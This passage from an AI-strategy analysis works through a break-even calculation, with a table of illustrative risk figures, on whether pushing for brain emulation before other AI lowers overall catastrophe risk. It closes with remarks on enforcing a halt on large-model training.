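A break-even calculation shows how confident a supporter of emulation would need to be that a push for it would succeed. The numbers are illustrative and come from the earlier calculation of two transitions. The risk of catastrophe is 0.50 without a push, 0.45 if the push makes emulation come first, and 0.60 if it produces brain-derived AI first. To break even, the push has to succeed about two times in three, because a failure adds ten percentage points of risk while a success removes only five. Other assumptions give quite different answers.

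| Risk if emulation comes first | Risk if brain-derived AI comes first | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 80% |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 33% |

Few people in the debate would give a push for brain emulation a two-thirds chance of success. However, the calculation leaves out what is now the most likely result, that de novo AI arrives first and the push changes nothing. With that result included and the original numbers kept, the push is worthwhile only if it is at least twice as likely to produce emulation first as to produce brain-derived AI first. Suppose the push has a 97% chance of making no difference, a 1% chance of producing emulation first and a 2% chance of producing brain-derived AI first. The overall risk then rises from 0.50 to 0.5015. If the last two chances are swapped, the risk stays at 0.50.

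A long halt to de novo AI would make both of the rarer outcomes more likely, so a push would matter much more, but it would still have to meet the two-to-one ratio. Governments that wanted to fund emulation during a halt would therefore have to stop others from turning half-finished emulations into AI, which may be harder than stopping them from training large models.
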